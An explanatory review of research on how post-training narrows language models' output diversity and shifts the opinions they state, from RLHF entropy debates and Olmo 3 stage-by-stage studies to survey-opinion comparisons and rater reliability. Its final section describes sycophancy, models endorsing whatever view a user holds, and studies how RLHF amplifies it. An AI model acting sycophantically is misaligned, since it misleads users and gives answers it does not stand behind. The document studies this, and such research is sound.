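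OpenAI did train the next model, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. A follow-up post compared it with text-davinci-002 and with code-davinci-002, the base model behind both. The post measured the entropy of each model's next token after several requests for a random number. The RLHF model lacked the fixation on 97. Across four prompts, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the other two, and on one further prompt it was the lowest of the three. So few prompts can't establish much, but they cast doubt on the assumption that RLHF always narrows a model more than fine-tuning does.

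Critics replied that token entropy was the wrong measure. Researchers at OpenAI had once overtrained a model against a reward model for positive sentiment, and its stories then drifted towards a wedding party however they began. Entropy could look normal even though every story ended in the same place, because each sentence might still be hard to predict. Users also found that text-davinci-003 wrote cheerful rhymes even when they wanted other kinds of verse, while text-davinci-002 was easy to steer away from them. When researchers collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT, more than 90% were the same 25. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, still lists a severe loss of diversity as a side effect of preference learning, although its definition of mode collapse also covers instruction-tuning.

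### Varied wording, same outline

Li and colleagues later found evidence for the critics' point. They gave 80 short prompts to Llama 2 70B and a post-trained version of it, and collected 100 answers per prompt from each. They sampled the base model more conservatively so that short word sequences were about equally varied in the two sets of answers. Even so, the post-trained model repeated long passages across answers far more often. On average, its most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the answers, and a quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, about a sentence.

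The repeated passages also came in the same order. Answers to a question about the differences between Python and JavaScript shared several long phrases, with varied text in between. The base model's answers had no such shared sequence. Counting distinct words would not reveal this pattern, nor would measuring the entropy of a single token within a varied stretch.

Li and colleagues also found that the post-trained model was more confident than the base model only when continuing its own text. In that case, it gave its most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the base model. On text written by people, it was slightly less certain than the base model.

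The post-trained models also predicted human-written web pages, scientific papers and news less well than their base models did. They were worse even on datasets of conversations with assistants, which resemble what post-training prepares them for, and they remained worse after further training on each kind of text. Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs to be able to predict its own future sentences to write a long, coherent answer, so good long answers may require some narrowing. That is plausible, but the comparison can't show that the narrowing is unavoidable.

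Some narrowing is intended. If a model estimates that a claim is 80% likely to be true and samples its answers in that proportion, it will say "yes" to about eight users in ten and "no" to the rest. One reply to the 2022 post argued that an assistant should instead say "probably" every time. Its answers would then have no variety, but each user would learn more from them.

### Early comparisons of SFT with RLHF

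*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) was an early controlled test. Its main model, LLaMA 7B, is long out of date, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. The design is still valuable because people supplied the preference data and the researchers measured the same model before and after RLHF.

For the first task, they trained the model to summarise Reddit posts by imitating existing summaries of about 120,000 posts. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons by human annotators and ran RLHF with a KL penalty of β = 0.05. In theory, a penalty this weak lets RLHF turn a modest majority preference into near-certainty. To measure variety, they drew 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs, compared the outputs' wording and meaning, and counted how often sentences from different outputs contradicted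 or implied one another.

RLHF substantially reduced the variety of outputs for a single input. On some measures it also made outputs for different inputs more alike, though this effect was smaller. But GPT-4, used in place of human judges, rated the RLHF model's outputs higher than the SFT model's, and the gap widened as the test inputs became less like the training data, for example when a model trained on Reddit posts had to summarise news articles.

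On the second task, following instructions, however, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. One possible reason is that the example answers came from different sources. Humans wrote the Reddit summaries, but the instruction-following model learned from the answers of text-davinci-003, which was itself an RLHF model. If those answers were already narrow, RLHF had less variety left to remove. Kirk and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two tasks differ in other ways too.

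O'Mahony and colleagues distinguished the spread of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished outputs in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024). In a controlled series of models, SFT and the reward-based step affected the two differently. A stage can therefore look harmless on one measure and damaging on the other, which helps explain why the argument of 2022 and 2023 was so hard to settle.

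In mathematics and similar tasks, researchers often measure variety indirectly, by the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. Dang and colleagues, in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), found that during supervised fine-tuning the first attempt became more accurate while the chance of success over many attempts fell rapidly, and that reinforcement learning did not reverse this fall. The model had converged on a single line of reasoning and a single answer for each question, so when the first attempt failed, the others usually did too.

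### Olmo 3 at every stage

Each of these studies covered a different model, task and kind of data. Karouzos and colleagues instead studied one family, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, across three training routes that start from the same base model. They tested 13 versions on 15 tasks, ranging from summaries, code and mathematics to stories and conversations about contested values.

The Think route begins with SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and continues with DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Instruct route has the same three kinds of training, but its 2.2 million SFT examples come from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six variants that differ mostly in what the program rewards.

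The main measure was semantic diversity across 16 answers to the same prompt. The figures below are averages over the 15 tasks, and each change is a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Route | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93% |

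Both full routes therefore lose about two thirds of the base model's variety, most of it at SFT. The researchers sampled all models at a temperature of 0.6, which favours probable tokens more than the 1.0 recommended by the base model's developers. In ordinary use, the base model may be more varied than these figures suggest, and the true loss may be larger.

In the Instruct row, SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of its diversity, and training on the broader examples then recovered a median of 40% of the loss. Variety lost at one stage can therefore partly return at the next, at least when the new examples are more varied. But the two routes differ in their starting points as well as their data, and Karouzos and colleagues accept that some of the recovery may come simply from retraining a collapsed model.

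DPO lowered diversity by 23 points in Instruct and only 4 in Think. Think had little diversity left by then, but this explains only part of the gap, because DPO also removed a smaller share of what remained, about 11% compared with about 37% for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues argue that when a model's answers are already alike, the preferred and rejected answers in each pair are both close to what it would write anyway, so training on them changes little.

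The averages also hide large differences between tasks. These are the semantic diversity scores for Instruct on five of them:

| Task | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.223 | 0.075 | 0.072 |
| Short stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| Conversations about values (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
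| Difficult requests from real users (WildBench) | 0.335 | 0.129 | 0.122 | 0.118 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.078 |

On news summaries, DPO removed more than half of the base model's diversity, while SFT removed relatively little. On stories, conversations about values and user requests, most of the loss occurred during SFT. On school mathematics, DPO increased diversity, and reinforcement learning then removed more than DPO had added. Kirk and colleagues found a contrast similar to the one between summaries and user requests here, as preference training in their experiments narrowed summaries but not answers to instructions.

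None of this tests human feedback directly, because Olmo 3's preference pairs come from treating the larger of two models' answers as the better one and, for Instruct, also from judgements by GPT models. Human raters might have produced a larger or smaller effect than these 4 and 23 points.

RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is nearly harmless to variety, because RL-Zero also changed the model much less. A model that has hardly changed will naturally keep its variety. RL-Zero solved between 50% and 61% of the school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. On stories, a judging model preferred RL-Zero's versions to the base model's only about half the time. These runs had no KL penalty, so in theory only the starting point and the length of training protected the alternatives.

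The loss of diversity also depended on the type of reward. The variant rewarded for following instructions retained 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while one rewarded for working code retained 88%. Losses were larger on Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, where three of the six variants lost about half of the base model's diversity.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the Think models' low diversity. They made the models answer without reasoning. They report that this recovered no diversity, and conclude that training had built the narrowness into the model itself. Their scores support this for most tasks but not for summaries. Without reasoning, diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit summaries, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 on news summaries. The news summaries also became much worse, so the extra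 variety may consist largely of bad summaries.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers?

A model that stops making mistakes will usually give less varied answers, since there are more ways to be wrong than right. To see how much of the loss was harmless in this way, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks on which a program can check the answers, and measured diversity among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. If the loss disappears among the correct answers, post-training has only removed errors, but if it is just as large, post-training has made correct answers more alike.

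The share of the fall in variety that remained among correct answers differed widely between tasks. It was less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 38% on MBPP, another programming set. It was between 57% and 64% on mathematics, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions with checkable constraints.

These shares can make the loss sound larger than it is, because the base model's correct answers were not very varied to begin with. In mathematics, they had a Vendi score of about 1.7, meaning about 1.7 effectively different answers, and post-training lowered this to between 1.3 and 1.6. The base model got only about half of its 16 attempts right, whereas the post-trained models got about 15 right on the easier problems.

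This narrowing makes it less useful to sample many answers and take the most frequent one, a common way to improve accuracy. On school mathematics, this method raised the base model's accuracy by 24% and Think's by only 0.4%. Think had less to gain because it was already right far more often, but 16 nearly identical solutions also provide little independent evidence. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions, taking the most frequent answer made every model less accurate because the models' answers tended to converge on the misconception.

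Stories have no correct answers, so this split can't be made for them. The base model's 16 stories per prompt amounted to 6.9 effectively different ones, and those of Think and Instruct to about 2.6. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, chose the post-trained models' stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Each reader therefore probably gets a better story, but one more like the stories other readers get. Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity on the conversations about values, but it is impossible to tell from the drop in the score which views disappeared.

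### Does imitation itself narrow a model?

Experiments by Skobelev and colleagues suggest that imitating examples does not always narrow a model, even though SFT accounted for the largest share of the loss in Olmo 3. They measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, which they call the collision probability. If 60% of people answer "yes" and 40% "no", two random people give the same answer with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If a model's answers split 95/5, two of them match with probability 0.905. Dividing the model's probability by the people's gives 1.74. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model is as varied as the people, and a ratio below 1 that it is more varied.

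Training on a small sample tends to push this ratio above 1, even when the errors average to zero. Suppose two models trained on different small samples from this population end up at 80/20 and 40/60. Their average is 60/40, but their collision probabilities are 0.68 and 0.52, which average 0.60 instead of the population's 0.52. Random errors therefore make a typical model look less varied than the population.

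A model can instead end up too varied if it starts by spreading its probability over too many answers and sees too little data to correct this. Skobelev and colleagues confirmed both effects by training 10,000 small models on an artificial language whose true probabilities they knew. Models that started from random weights were too varied when trained on the least data, and most of those trained on more data were too uniform.

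They also proved that the difference between the two collision probabilities can never exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model. If that divergence is 0.01, the difference is at most 0.1, and it shrinks to zero as the model approaches the target. SFT minimises this divergence, so with enough data from a varied source it should reproduce the source's variety.

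To test this with people's answers, they fine-tuned four small models on three large opinion surveys and compared each model with respondents from the same demographic group. Before fine-tuning, three of the models were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where 1 is the human level. The fourth started close to 1, but the first few examples made it more uniform, raising its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. After about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on every survey. On programming problems, two of the models began more varied than human programmers and two less varied, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

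The models in these experiments had already been through post-training, and the target was a large sample of human answers. Ordinary SFT instead trains a model to imitate the developers' example answers. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found that when models write those examples, drawing them from several different models can reduce the collapse. So SFT seems to pass on the variety of its examples. In Olmo 3, diversity fell much more steeply when the model imitated two teacher models than when it imitated a wider range of sources. Yet Think and Instruct ended with nearly the same diversity, so the broader examples affected when the loss happened more than its final size.

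### Random numbers and plausible next steps

The effect of each training stage is easy to see in requests for random numbers, because they have few possible answers. West and Potts had found that post-trained models return a few numbers, such as 7, disproportionately often. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) traced how this develops in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*. They tested OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 after every stage on 15 tasks, such as rolling a die or picking a prime number under 50. For each task, they began the model's answer in 100 different ways, from formal to silly, and collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening.

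The base models' most likely digit depended on how the opening was phrased. It might be 7 with one phrasing and 1 with another. After SFT, all 100 openings led to nearly the same distribution, which closely resembled the base model's distribution for one of the openings. Some resemblance was to be expected, since the researchers picked the closest of 100 candidates after seeing the result, but most of the other candidates were much further away.

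DPO and the final reinforcement learning stage then concentrated probability on the options that were already common in that distribution. In OLMo 2, these options ended up with about 1.43 times the probability they had in the base model, and in Tülu 3 with about 1.28 times. Probability did not concentrate this way when the task was to choose an integer from 1 to 500.

Here, SFT removes most of the variation in answers between phrasings of a request, and later training narrows the range of answers to any one phrasing. For a user who rewords a question to get a different answer, the loss at the SFT stage is the main obstacle. The later narrowing fits the theory of preference training, in which small differences in reward become large differences in probability. A reward model also scores each answer on its own, so an answer such as 7 gets the same score however often the model has given it,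 and the reward does not favour an even spread.

A broader measure is the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next steps a model has at each point in a text. Samanta and colleagues cite a measurement by Yang and Holtzman (2025) in which this number falls from about 12 in base models to about 1.2 in post-trained ones. If those averages held over five successive steps, a base model would have about 250,000 plausible routes and a post-trained model two or three. Post-training therefore leaves a model with a tenth of its options at each step, but with more than a third of its diversity by Karouzos and colleagues' measure of meaning. Both figures can be right because many of the base model's routes may have led to much the same content. The branching factor was compared only before and after post-training, so it can't show which stage caused the fall.

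### A study that found no added effect

Unlike most of this work, Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, concludes that post-training does not cause the familiar "AI voice". Mahapatra counted 24 stylistic features in model-written essays, including headers, bullet points, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into", and divided the frequency of each by its frequency in human text. Base models already differed widely from human text. In four pairs of base and post-trained models, the further change after post-training was not statistically significant.

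The test is too weak to support that conclusion. In three of the four pairs, the average ratio rose after post-training, from 4.0 to 10.9 in one Llama model, from 2.9 to 7.0 in Mistral and from 8 to 105 in OLMo. In the fourth, another Llama model, it fell from 12.4 to 10.6. The mean increase across the four pairs was 373%, but with so few pairs and such scattered values, even a large effect could fail to be statistically significant. Headers are also so rare in the human text used for comparison that the post-trained OLMo model's use of them accounts for more than four fifths of its average.

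All 15 of the study's prompts asked for expository essays, which contain more headers and phrases like "in conclusion" than the mixture of documents on the web. Part of the difference from human text therefore comes from the kind of text people request, and the base models showed it too. But a ratio of frequencies does not measure how much a model's answers differ from one another, so even a firm null result would not change the evidence on variety.

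*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) controls for context more carefully by having a base model and its post-trained version continue the same human-written opening at the same length. The post-trained continuations shared fewer exact passages with a large index of human text than the base model's did. Post-training therefore moved the writing further from ordinary human text even with the opening held fixed, although this comparison too does not separate the stages of post-training.

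### The share due to preference training

SFT accounts for most of the variety lost in both Olmo 3 Instruct and Olmo 3 Think, and it also made the most abrupt change in the random-number tasks. DPO accounts for about 35% of the loss in Instruct and about 6% in Think. The change in diversity varies even more between tasks, from a loss of more than half the base model's diversity on news summaries to a slight gain on school mathematics.

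Those percentages concern preferences that came largely from models. The clearest evidence on human preferences is still Kirk and colleagues' comparison, in which RLHF substantially reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference to variety in answers to instructions. This is evidence that human feedback can narrow a model beyond what SFT has done, but it comes from only two tasks and small, old models, and it provides no figure applicable to a current assistant.

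The stage-by-stage figures probably also understate the influence of preference training. The models that wrote Olmo 3's SFT examples had already been through post-training, and any narrowness they acquired from human feedback would be counted as an effect of SFT, as may have happened with text-davinci-002. To separate the effects of SFT and preference training, researchers would have to fine-tune a modern base model on varied answers written only by people, apply RLHF with human raters, and measure variety after each step. Until someone does this, the evidence supports at most the conclusion that preference training directly causes between very little and about a third of the average loss, plus an unknown amount through the examples that models imitate.

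## How post-training changes the opinions a model states

Diversity scores show how much post-training narrows a model's answers, but not which views disappear. To find out, researchers ask models survey questions and compare their answers with people's. A model's "opinion" here means the position it states, whether or not it has anything like a belief.

In several of these comparisons, post-trained models are further to the political left than base models. Some also show that a post-trained model may give a group's most common answer nearly every time, even when the group is divided. A left-right score does not measure this change.

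### How researchers read an opinion off a model

Multiple-choice questions measure a model's opinions with the least compute. Researchers show the model a survey question with options labelled A to D and record the probability it gives each letter as the next token. They rescale these probabilities to add up to 100% and treat the result as the model's distribution of opinion. One run gives the whole distribution, but users rarely ask for a letter, and if a model puts 90% on option B, its answers in paragraphs may still not support B.

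Another method is to collect many free-text answers and have a second model match each one to a survey option. This is closer to how people ordinarily use models, but the second model makes mistakes. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 such matches with a human annotator's and found 74% agreement. Researchers can also ask a model what percentage of the public would choose each option. This shows the model's estimate of other people's views, not the view it states by default.

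The order of the options can distort a multiple-choice result, because models often favour a position in the list whatever it contains. Suppose a model has no leaning on a yes/no question but always gives the first option 70%. It will seem to favour whichever answer comes first. Researchers can average over both orders or not show the model the options, as Grief-Albert and colleagues did for their main results. When they instead labelled the options with letters, the Qwen3 base model with 8 billion parameters came closest to the public, while the one with 14 billion did about as badly as an even spread over the options. They suspect that the larger model had a stronger bias towards certain positions.

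The opinions a model states also depend on how the question is worded. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) put 89 political statements to 11 models. They used each statement in its original form, a paraphrase, and a version expressing the opposite politics, and combined each version with ten different ways of asking. They scored a model as neutral when it agreed with both a statement and its opposite, since this reflects a habit of agreeing rather than an ideology. The scores were often unstable across these variations. The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, also exaggerated the leaning of some models, including GPT-3.5, compared with questions from the World Values Survey, an established social science instrument.

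Comparing a model's answers with those of different groups can mislead, because a model that picks options at random will most resemble the groups whose answers are most evenly spread. On the 59 economic questions that Grief-Albert and colleagues used, such a model would look conservative, with answers 23.5 percentage points from those of very conservative Americans and 34.3 points from those of very liberal ones.

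### Near-unanimous approval of Joe Biden

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for much of the later work. It took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now obsolete, with those of the US public and 60 groups within it.

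Their similarity score accounts for the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale that ends in "not at all". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away out of a possible three, so it scores 0.67, while one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

The base models came closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well off, though even the last two of these models gave answers on religion that were closer to those of conservatives. AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled the base models, so feedback did not shift every model in the same way.

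The RLHF model text-davinci-003 resembled both liberals and conservatives less than OpenAI's base model davinci did. Davinci's similarity scores were 0.774 with liberals and 0.773 with conservatives, while text-davinci-003's were 0.721 and 0.683. The RLHF model looked liberal because it had lost more of its resemblance to conservatives.

Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. For example, it assigned more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden, then US president. Santurkar and colleagues tested whether such answers exaggerated a real group's views by sharpening each group's answers until the most common one dominated. On contentious topics, the model's answers converged on the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. One would expect this pattern if training amplified a majority preference among raters, but the study could not observe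 those preferences.

The comparison with davinci is also imperfect, because text-davinci-003 came from a different base model, code-davinci-002, which the study did not include. Text-davinci-002 is a closer comparison, because it has the same base but OpenAI trained it without RLHF. It scored 0.767 with liberals and 0.748 with conservatives. The gap between the two groups therefore already existed after supervised fine-tuning, and it was twice as large in the RLHF model.

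### Which stage moves a model's stance

Faulborn and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally leaned further left than base models. Most of the models they tested date from 2023, and they compared models only before and after all of post-training.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did the post-training themselves so they could study each stage separately. They fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on example answers, then applied preference training with three algorithms. During training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

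SFT changed the models' stances quickly, in a direction that depended on the examples. After SFT on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, one Llama 3 model was 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration, and it reached that level within the first tenth of training. After SFT on Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers, the same base model was only 1 point more neutral but 15 points more supportive. These shifts matched the relevant texts that the researchers sampled, of which 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Since the WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5, the Llama model probably copied the older model's neutrality.

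Bhatia and colleagues describe preference training on two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, as having minimal effect, but some of their figures show larger changes. With UltraFeedback, answers on climate change became 20 points more supportive under PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm long used for RLHF, and 27 points more supportive under SimPO, a method related to DPO. Neutral answers became 5 to 24 points less common across all three topics for which they give figures and all three algorithms.

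The researchers think the effect is generally smaller because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in length, tone and style, and seldom in stance. To test this, they had a model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one rejecting it. When the supportive answer was always the preferred one, DPO made one model's answers on immigration 53 points more supportive. PPO left them almost unchanged, which the researchers attribute to its KL penalty. Preference training can therefore change a model's stated opinions a lot, but only if the paired answers differ in opinion.

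*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct's bias towards harmless options and found no change during supervised fine-tuning, then a sharp jump at direct preference optimization (DPO). Olmo 3 32B Think went through the same stages without acquiring the bias. Instruct's preference pairs compare chat answers, while Think's compare strong and weak reasoning, so the content of the pairs seems to matter more than the use of DPO itself.

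Some social leanings change less than this. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested a small OLMo 2 model on pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. A model with no preference would favour the more stereotyped sentence in 50% of pairs. This model favoured it in 59.1% after SFT, 59.9% after DPO and 59.4% near the end of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

A change in a model's stance doesn't have to come from political examples. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically slanted text in pretraining data as in post-training data. A general habit, such as supporting whatever a question proposes, could change a model's answers on immigration even if few examples mentioned it.

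### Slant in reward models

Researchers can look for political preferences in a reward model's scores without asking a language model to write anything. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had three open reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The preference was strong on climate change but reversed on taxation.

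Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using everyday facts and science questions with political content removed. In 11 of 12 cases, these models also scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. The researchers could not fully explain this. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the political statements, so differences in how it phrased the two sides may have contributed.

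*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. When seven open reward models scored answers to Pew survey questions, their scores best matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. Both studies included UltraRM and a reward model from OpenAssistant, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the difference.

The methods differ more. Fulay and colleagues checked which of two partisan statements a reward model scored higher. Elle turned the scores for all the options into a distribution and measured its distance from each group's answers. If a reward model scores the options almost equally, that distribution is nearly even, so it is closest to the groups whose answers are most evenly spread. This may partly explain both Elle's result and the resemblance that Santurkar and colleagues found between base models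 and poorer Americans.

Some of the slant comes from the language model that developers turn into a reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma to score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. In an earlier comparison of two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest.

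Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the pretrained Llama and Gemma models. A reward model's score therefore combines the raters' choices with leanings from pretraining. Two developers who collected identical human preferences but started from different models could reward somewhat different values.

### Answering as the public or describing it

Grief-Albert and colleagues argue that studies of simulated public opinion conflict partly because they test two different abilities. In emulation, a model answers as one individual at a time, and the answers together form a distribution of opinion. In estimation, the model states the public's distribution directly.

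The study tested three pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, on 59 four-option questions from a 2019 Pew survey about the economy. It used seven conditions: the general public, Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people. To emulate these groups, each model gave 100 free-text answers to every question. The base models continued an interview in which the participant had just said, for example, "I am a Democrat." The post-trained models were instructed to answer as such a person.

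The table shows the average distance from the real answers in percentage points, so lower is better. An even spread over the four options would score 27.1.

| Model pair | Emulation: base | Emulation: post-trained | Estimation: base | Estimation: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8 | 37.2 | 27.8 | 28.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4 | 42.7 | 22.3 | 18.5 |

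The base models were better at emulation in all seven conditions, but they beat an even spread of answers in only 11 of 21 comparisons. On a second measure, which penalises an answer less if it is close to the right one on the scale, they beat it in 20 of 21. The post-trained models were further from the public's answers than an even spread was, largely because they repeated themselves. Their answers to a question shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word sequences as the base models' answers, even though the researchers had raised the sampling temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

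Post-training helped the Qwen model and the larger Olmo model estimate how opinion divides, but made little difference to the smaller Olmo model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, did best, with an average distance of 14.2 points. Post-trained models can thus estimate the division of opinion roughly and still fail to reproduce it when they play one respondent after another.

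Post-training also widened the differences between groups. On average, the distances between pairs of the six named groups were about 70% of their real size in the base models' answers and about twice their real size in the post-trained models' answers. The base models' answers also more accurately reflected which groups were close together and which were far apart. Their distances had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with the real ones, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models.

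Favouring each group's most common answer can produce this kind of exaggeration. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, a difference of 20 points. A model that gives each group's majority answer 95% of the time will show a difference of 90 points. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other support the policy, the same model will show no difference. This may be why the post-trained models were also less accurate about which groups resemble each other.

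The instructions may have made the post-trained models look worse. For a named group, the instructions were to give "the response" that a person with that attribute would give, which could have led models to give the most typical one. However, for the general public, the instructions were to give the full range of American opinion, and two of the three post-trained models did about as badly there. A separate weakness of the estimation results is that the models may have seen some of the survey's results in training, since Pew published the survey years before their training data ends.

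The comparison does not show which stage of post-training caused the change, and the Olmo 3 preference data came largely from models. It is therefore good evidence about post-training as a whole but weak evidence about human raters. It also covers only economic opinion, on which Americans divide strongly along party lines.

### Whose judgements enter the training

When people supply the preferences, they are seldom a cross-section of the public. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the opinions of OpenAI's post-trained models resembled those of the groups that reportedly supplied most of InstructGPT's raters. The people who rated answers for InstructGPT were mostly young, white or Southeast Asian, and college-educated. Almost none were 65 or older, and every model in the study represented older Americans poorly. The match does not prove that the raters caused the slant, since OpenAI has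 not said who rated answers for its commercial models.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, describe RLHF as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation, because it collects people's judgements and also determines what a system may say. Developers tell raters in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements. D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that RLHF falls short of established survey standards, including the basic requirement to define the population that the answers represent.

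Developers' own rules can also shape the opinions a model states. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, both public, describe how each company wants its models to behave. If a developer's rules require neutrality on abortion, and the developer trains the model on examples or scores that follow those rules, the model will tend towards neutrality even if the raters are divided on the issue.

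Whether that is a fault depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities. Raters can apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about facts or community standards, or have the authority to decide on the public's behalf. A developer who only wants its policy applied can overrule any rater who departs from it. A developer who claims that raters speak for the public needs a representative sample and cannot dismiss a minority's disagreement as error. Someone must also decide how to reconcile conflicting preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard RLHF largely avoids this question.

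Some ratings may not express a settled preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of ratings that the same person gave to the same or similar material on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, 136 of 683 such pairs differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

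In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points even though the two requests meant the same thing. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100, the maximum harm rating, and rated a reworded version of the request 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues explain such reversals with decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. The inconsistency in PluriHarms skewed the ratings in one direction, whereas random slips would mostly cancel out across many raters. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

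This evidence is limited as a criticism of RLHF. The PluriHarms test of wording used only three pairs of equivalent requests. Both datasets also record scores, whereas RLHF usually relies on comparisons, and a person who scores everything lower one day may still prefer the same one of two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons reflect stable preferences, especially those between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer. The problem is more serious for contested moral and political questions. If raters lean slightly one way because of a question's wording, the reward model will still learn that lean as a preference, and training can then amplify it.

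### Opinions that follow the user

A model's stated opinion can also depend on who is asking. A sycophantic model tends to endorse whatever view the user expresses, so it may tell one user that a tax cut is wise and another that it is reckless. Sycophancy therefore has no fixed political direction. Researchers can't detect sycophancy with survey questions that reveal nothing about the user, so a model can lean left on surveys and still agree with its conservative users.

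In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the formula for the optimal model to explain how preference training can increase sycophancy. They focus on false beliefs, where agreeing with the user is clearly a mistake. Agreement becomes more common if the formula's exponential reward factor is larger, on average, for answers that endorse the user's belief than for answers that correct it.

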